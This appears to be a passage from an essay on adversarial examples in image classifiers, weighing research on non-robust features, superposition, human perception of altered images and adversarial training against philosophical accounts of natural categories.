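Fixed relabelling is again the better test, and its result on CIFAR-10 is barely above chance. The ImageNet result is clearer, unless dogs dominate the nine classes as they did in Ilyas and colleagues' version. In that case, a network could beat chance (11%) by predicting "dog" too often.

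Crawford and colleagues found that such reconstructed images still contain non-robust features, which weakens the assumption behind the test but supports the idea of entanglement. The finding also undercuts Li and colleagues' conclusion that robust features are not enough for robustness, which they based on networks that were not very robust after training on reconstructed images. Crawford and colleagues reply that these networks had learned the fragile parts instead of the robust whole.

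If a faint pattern is the texture of a dog's nose, it is as much a property of dogs as the muzzle is, and people overlook it because their eyesight is limited.

### Blind spots of a single network

Other attacks, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, don't use any pattern in the data and barely affect other networks trained in the same way. When attacked images were flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured, those from a standard attack kept their false label 95% of the time. Adversarial bugs, which were designed to fool only one network, kept theirs 4% of the time, and 86% of the time the network went back to the right answer.

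The two kinds also respond to different changes in training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes, reduced the share of successful attacks that barely affected the other networks from 64% to 28% for the weakest attacks. But it did not change the average size of the alteration needed to manipulate the features that networks share. Adversarial training made that alteration about four times as large. This is the kind of causal tracing Buckner asked for, and it gives good reason to treat the blind spots as accidents of one training run. They also aren't useful artefacts, since Nakkiran's experiment showed that a network learns almost nothing about real photographs from them.

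### Features that share the same numbers

An attack that works on many networks might still exploit an artefact if all the networks make the same compromise. One such compromise is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature gets a direction in the layer's activation space, but the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

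Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for 100 unrelated features, and an attacker may change the strength of each feature by at most 0.1. Changing "dog" alone raises the network's reading for "dog" by 0.1. Changing the others as well adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the reading rises by 1.1. In ordinary pictures few of these features are active together, so the overlaps do little harm.

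Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to pick which of several classes had the most evidence. When a layer had as many numbers as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features.

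How often attacks transferred between networks depended on the data. When the evidence for different classes was independent, each training run arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for neighbouring classes tended to occur together, every run produced nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues found similar effects in image classifiers. In a network with a layer that had to represent ten classes using only two numbers, an attack that changed the classification from "lorry" to "car" also weakened "horse" and strengthened "ship". Over many attacks, the correlation between such side effects and the overlaps was 0.89, compared with 0.16 when the layer had ten numbers. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is always the cause.

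Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They found that toy networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they measured superposition indirectly. Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms in toy models, but caution that the formula for the attack doesn't by itself establish the cause. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images because the attacks contain mixtures of genuinely useful features. This explanation would reconcile their account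 with the results of Ilyas and colleagues, but they did not test it.

Superposition creates a problem for Buckner's proposal to compare methods. An overlap between "lorry" and "ship" results from how the network stores its features, although the statistics of the photographs help determine it. Networks trained on similar data tend to develop similar overlaps, so the artefact could recur with every architecture a researcher tried. Buckner anticipates this when he says we need to know which design choices produce a feature before we know what to vary.

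### What people perceive

The argument that these features lie outside human similarity assumes that people are insensitive to them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, questioned this in eight experiments without time pressure. In the first, people saw 48 strange computer-generated images that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as "bagel". Asked which of two labels the network had chosen, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When people could choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance.

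In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues argued that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Agreement with the networks varied widely from person to person and from image to image, and it fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of images and labels. Most of these images also had conspicuous patterns. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a tiny change to the image.

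Subtler changes to an image can mislead people who have little time to look. Zhou and Firestone describe a 2018 study by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues in which people saw images for 63 milliseconds and could mistake an altered image of a dog for a cat. To produce this effect, the researchers included a model of the human retina in the procedure that altered the images.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, measured the effect with and without time limits. In a test with brief viewing, they changed pixel values by up to 32 of 256 brightness steps, and people's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher than when the same change was upside down. Some of this increase may be because the change hid useful details, since a smaller difference remained when people could look for as long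 as they liked.

Three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, had no time limit and used changes of 2 to 16 steps. In one, people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, altered towards different classes, and had to say which looked more like a cat. They chose the version that networks rated more cat-like about 56% of the time. With changes of only two steps, the figure was 52%, while a network not used to make the images chose that version 85% of the time. Asking about the other class changed people's answers about the same pair, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted picture.

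So people are slightly sensitive to these patterns, but nobody would sort photographs by a cue that shifts their choices by only two percentage points. The patterns therefore still fail Quine's test of what untrained people group together. The results also fit the idea of entanglement, because people preferred the images made with one type of network, whose alterations tended to follow the edges of visible objects.

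### What robust training changes

If networks differ from people because they rely on the faint patterns, training them to ignore those patterns should make them more human-like. Adversarial training seems to do this only in part. People found the metamers that Feather and colleagues generated from adversarially trained networks easier to recognise than those from standard networks, but they still missed many.

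Haydn Jones and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) examined which changes to an image affect neither of two networks. Among four architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the overlap became high after adversarial training, even between quite different designs. But the overlap was smaller between a robust network and an ordinary one than between two networks trained in the same way.

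Springer and colleagues found that an ordinary network shared more features with a slightly robust network than with a much more robust one. They reconstructed test images from one network's features and had a different, ordinary network classify them. It classified 58% correctly when the source network was also ordinary, 80% when the source was slightly robust, and 56% when it was much more robust.

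This agreement is weaker evidence of naturalness than it seems, because adversarial training gives every network the same human assumption that changes below a certain size don't matter for similarity.

The protection from adversarial training is also far from complete. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell from 62% to 14% when they let attacks change each pixel value by up to sixteen brightness steps instead of eight. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% at eight steps and predicted that larger networks and more data would raise this only slowly, to a limit of about 90%. They estimated that people would also score about 90% on the same images, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

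Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this happens because a network with less superposition has room for fewer features of any kind. The drop in accuracy therefore need not mean that the discarded patterns carried information.

### Which patterns would count as natural

These researchers don't all discuss natural categories, but their criteria imply different answers about which features are natural for the data.

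| Source of the criterion | Would count as natural | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Buckner | Features that recur with very different methods and respond to intervention | Features that a design choice produces |
| Li and colleagues | Features useful under every way of training, mostly visible ones | Faint patterns useful under only one |
| Springer and colleagues | Visible features and their fine details | Quirks of the dataset |
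| Crawford and colleagues | Possibly, patterns that similar networks share | Blind spots of one network |
| Stevinson and colleagues; Gorton and Lewis | The features a network packs together | The overlaps between them |

The criteria conflict over the texture of a dog's nose. If contrastive networks ignored it, it would fail the test across training methods. But on a property-cluster view, there is good reason to count it as part of a natural category, even if not every learner finds it.

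The texture that phone software adds to pictures is harder to classify, because it might be useful under all four ways of training, and only a change of camera would reveal its source. The experiments on faint patterns changed the networks, the training or the finished pictures, but not the cameras, so we can't use them to work out how many of the patterns come from the animals.
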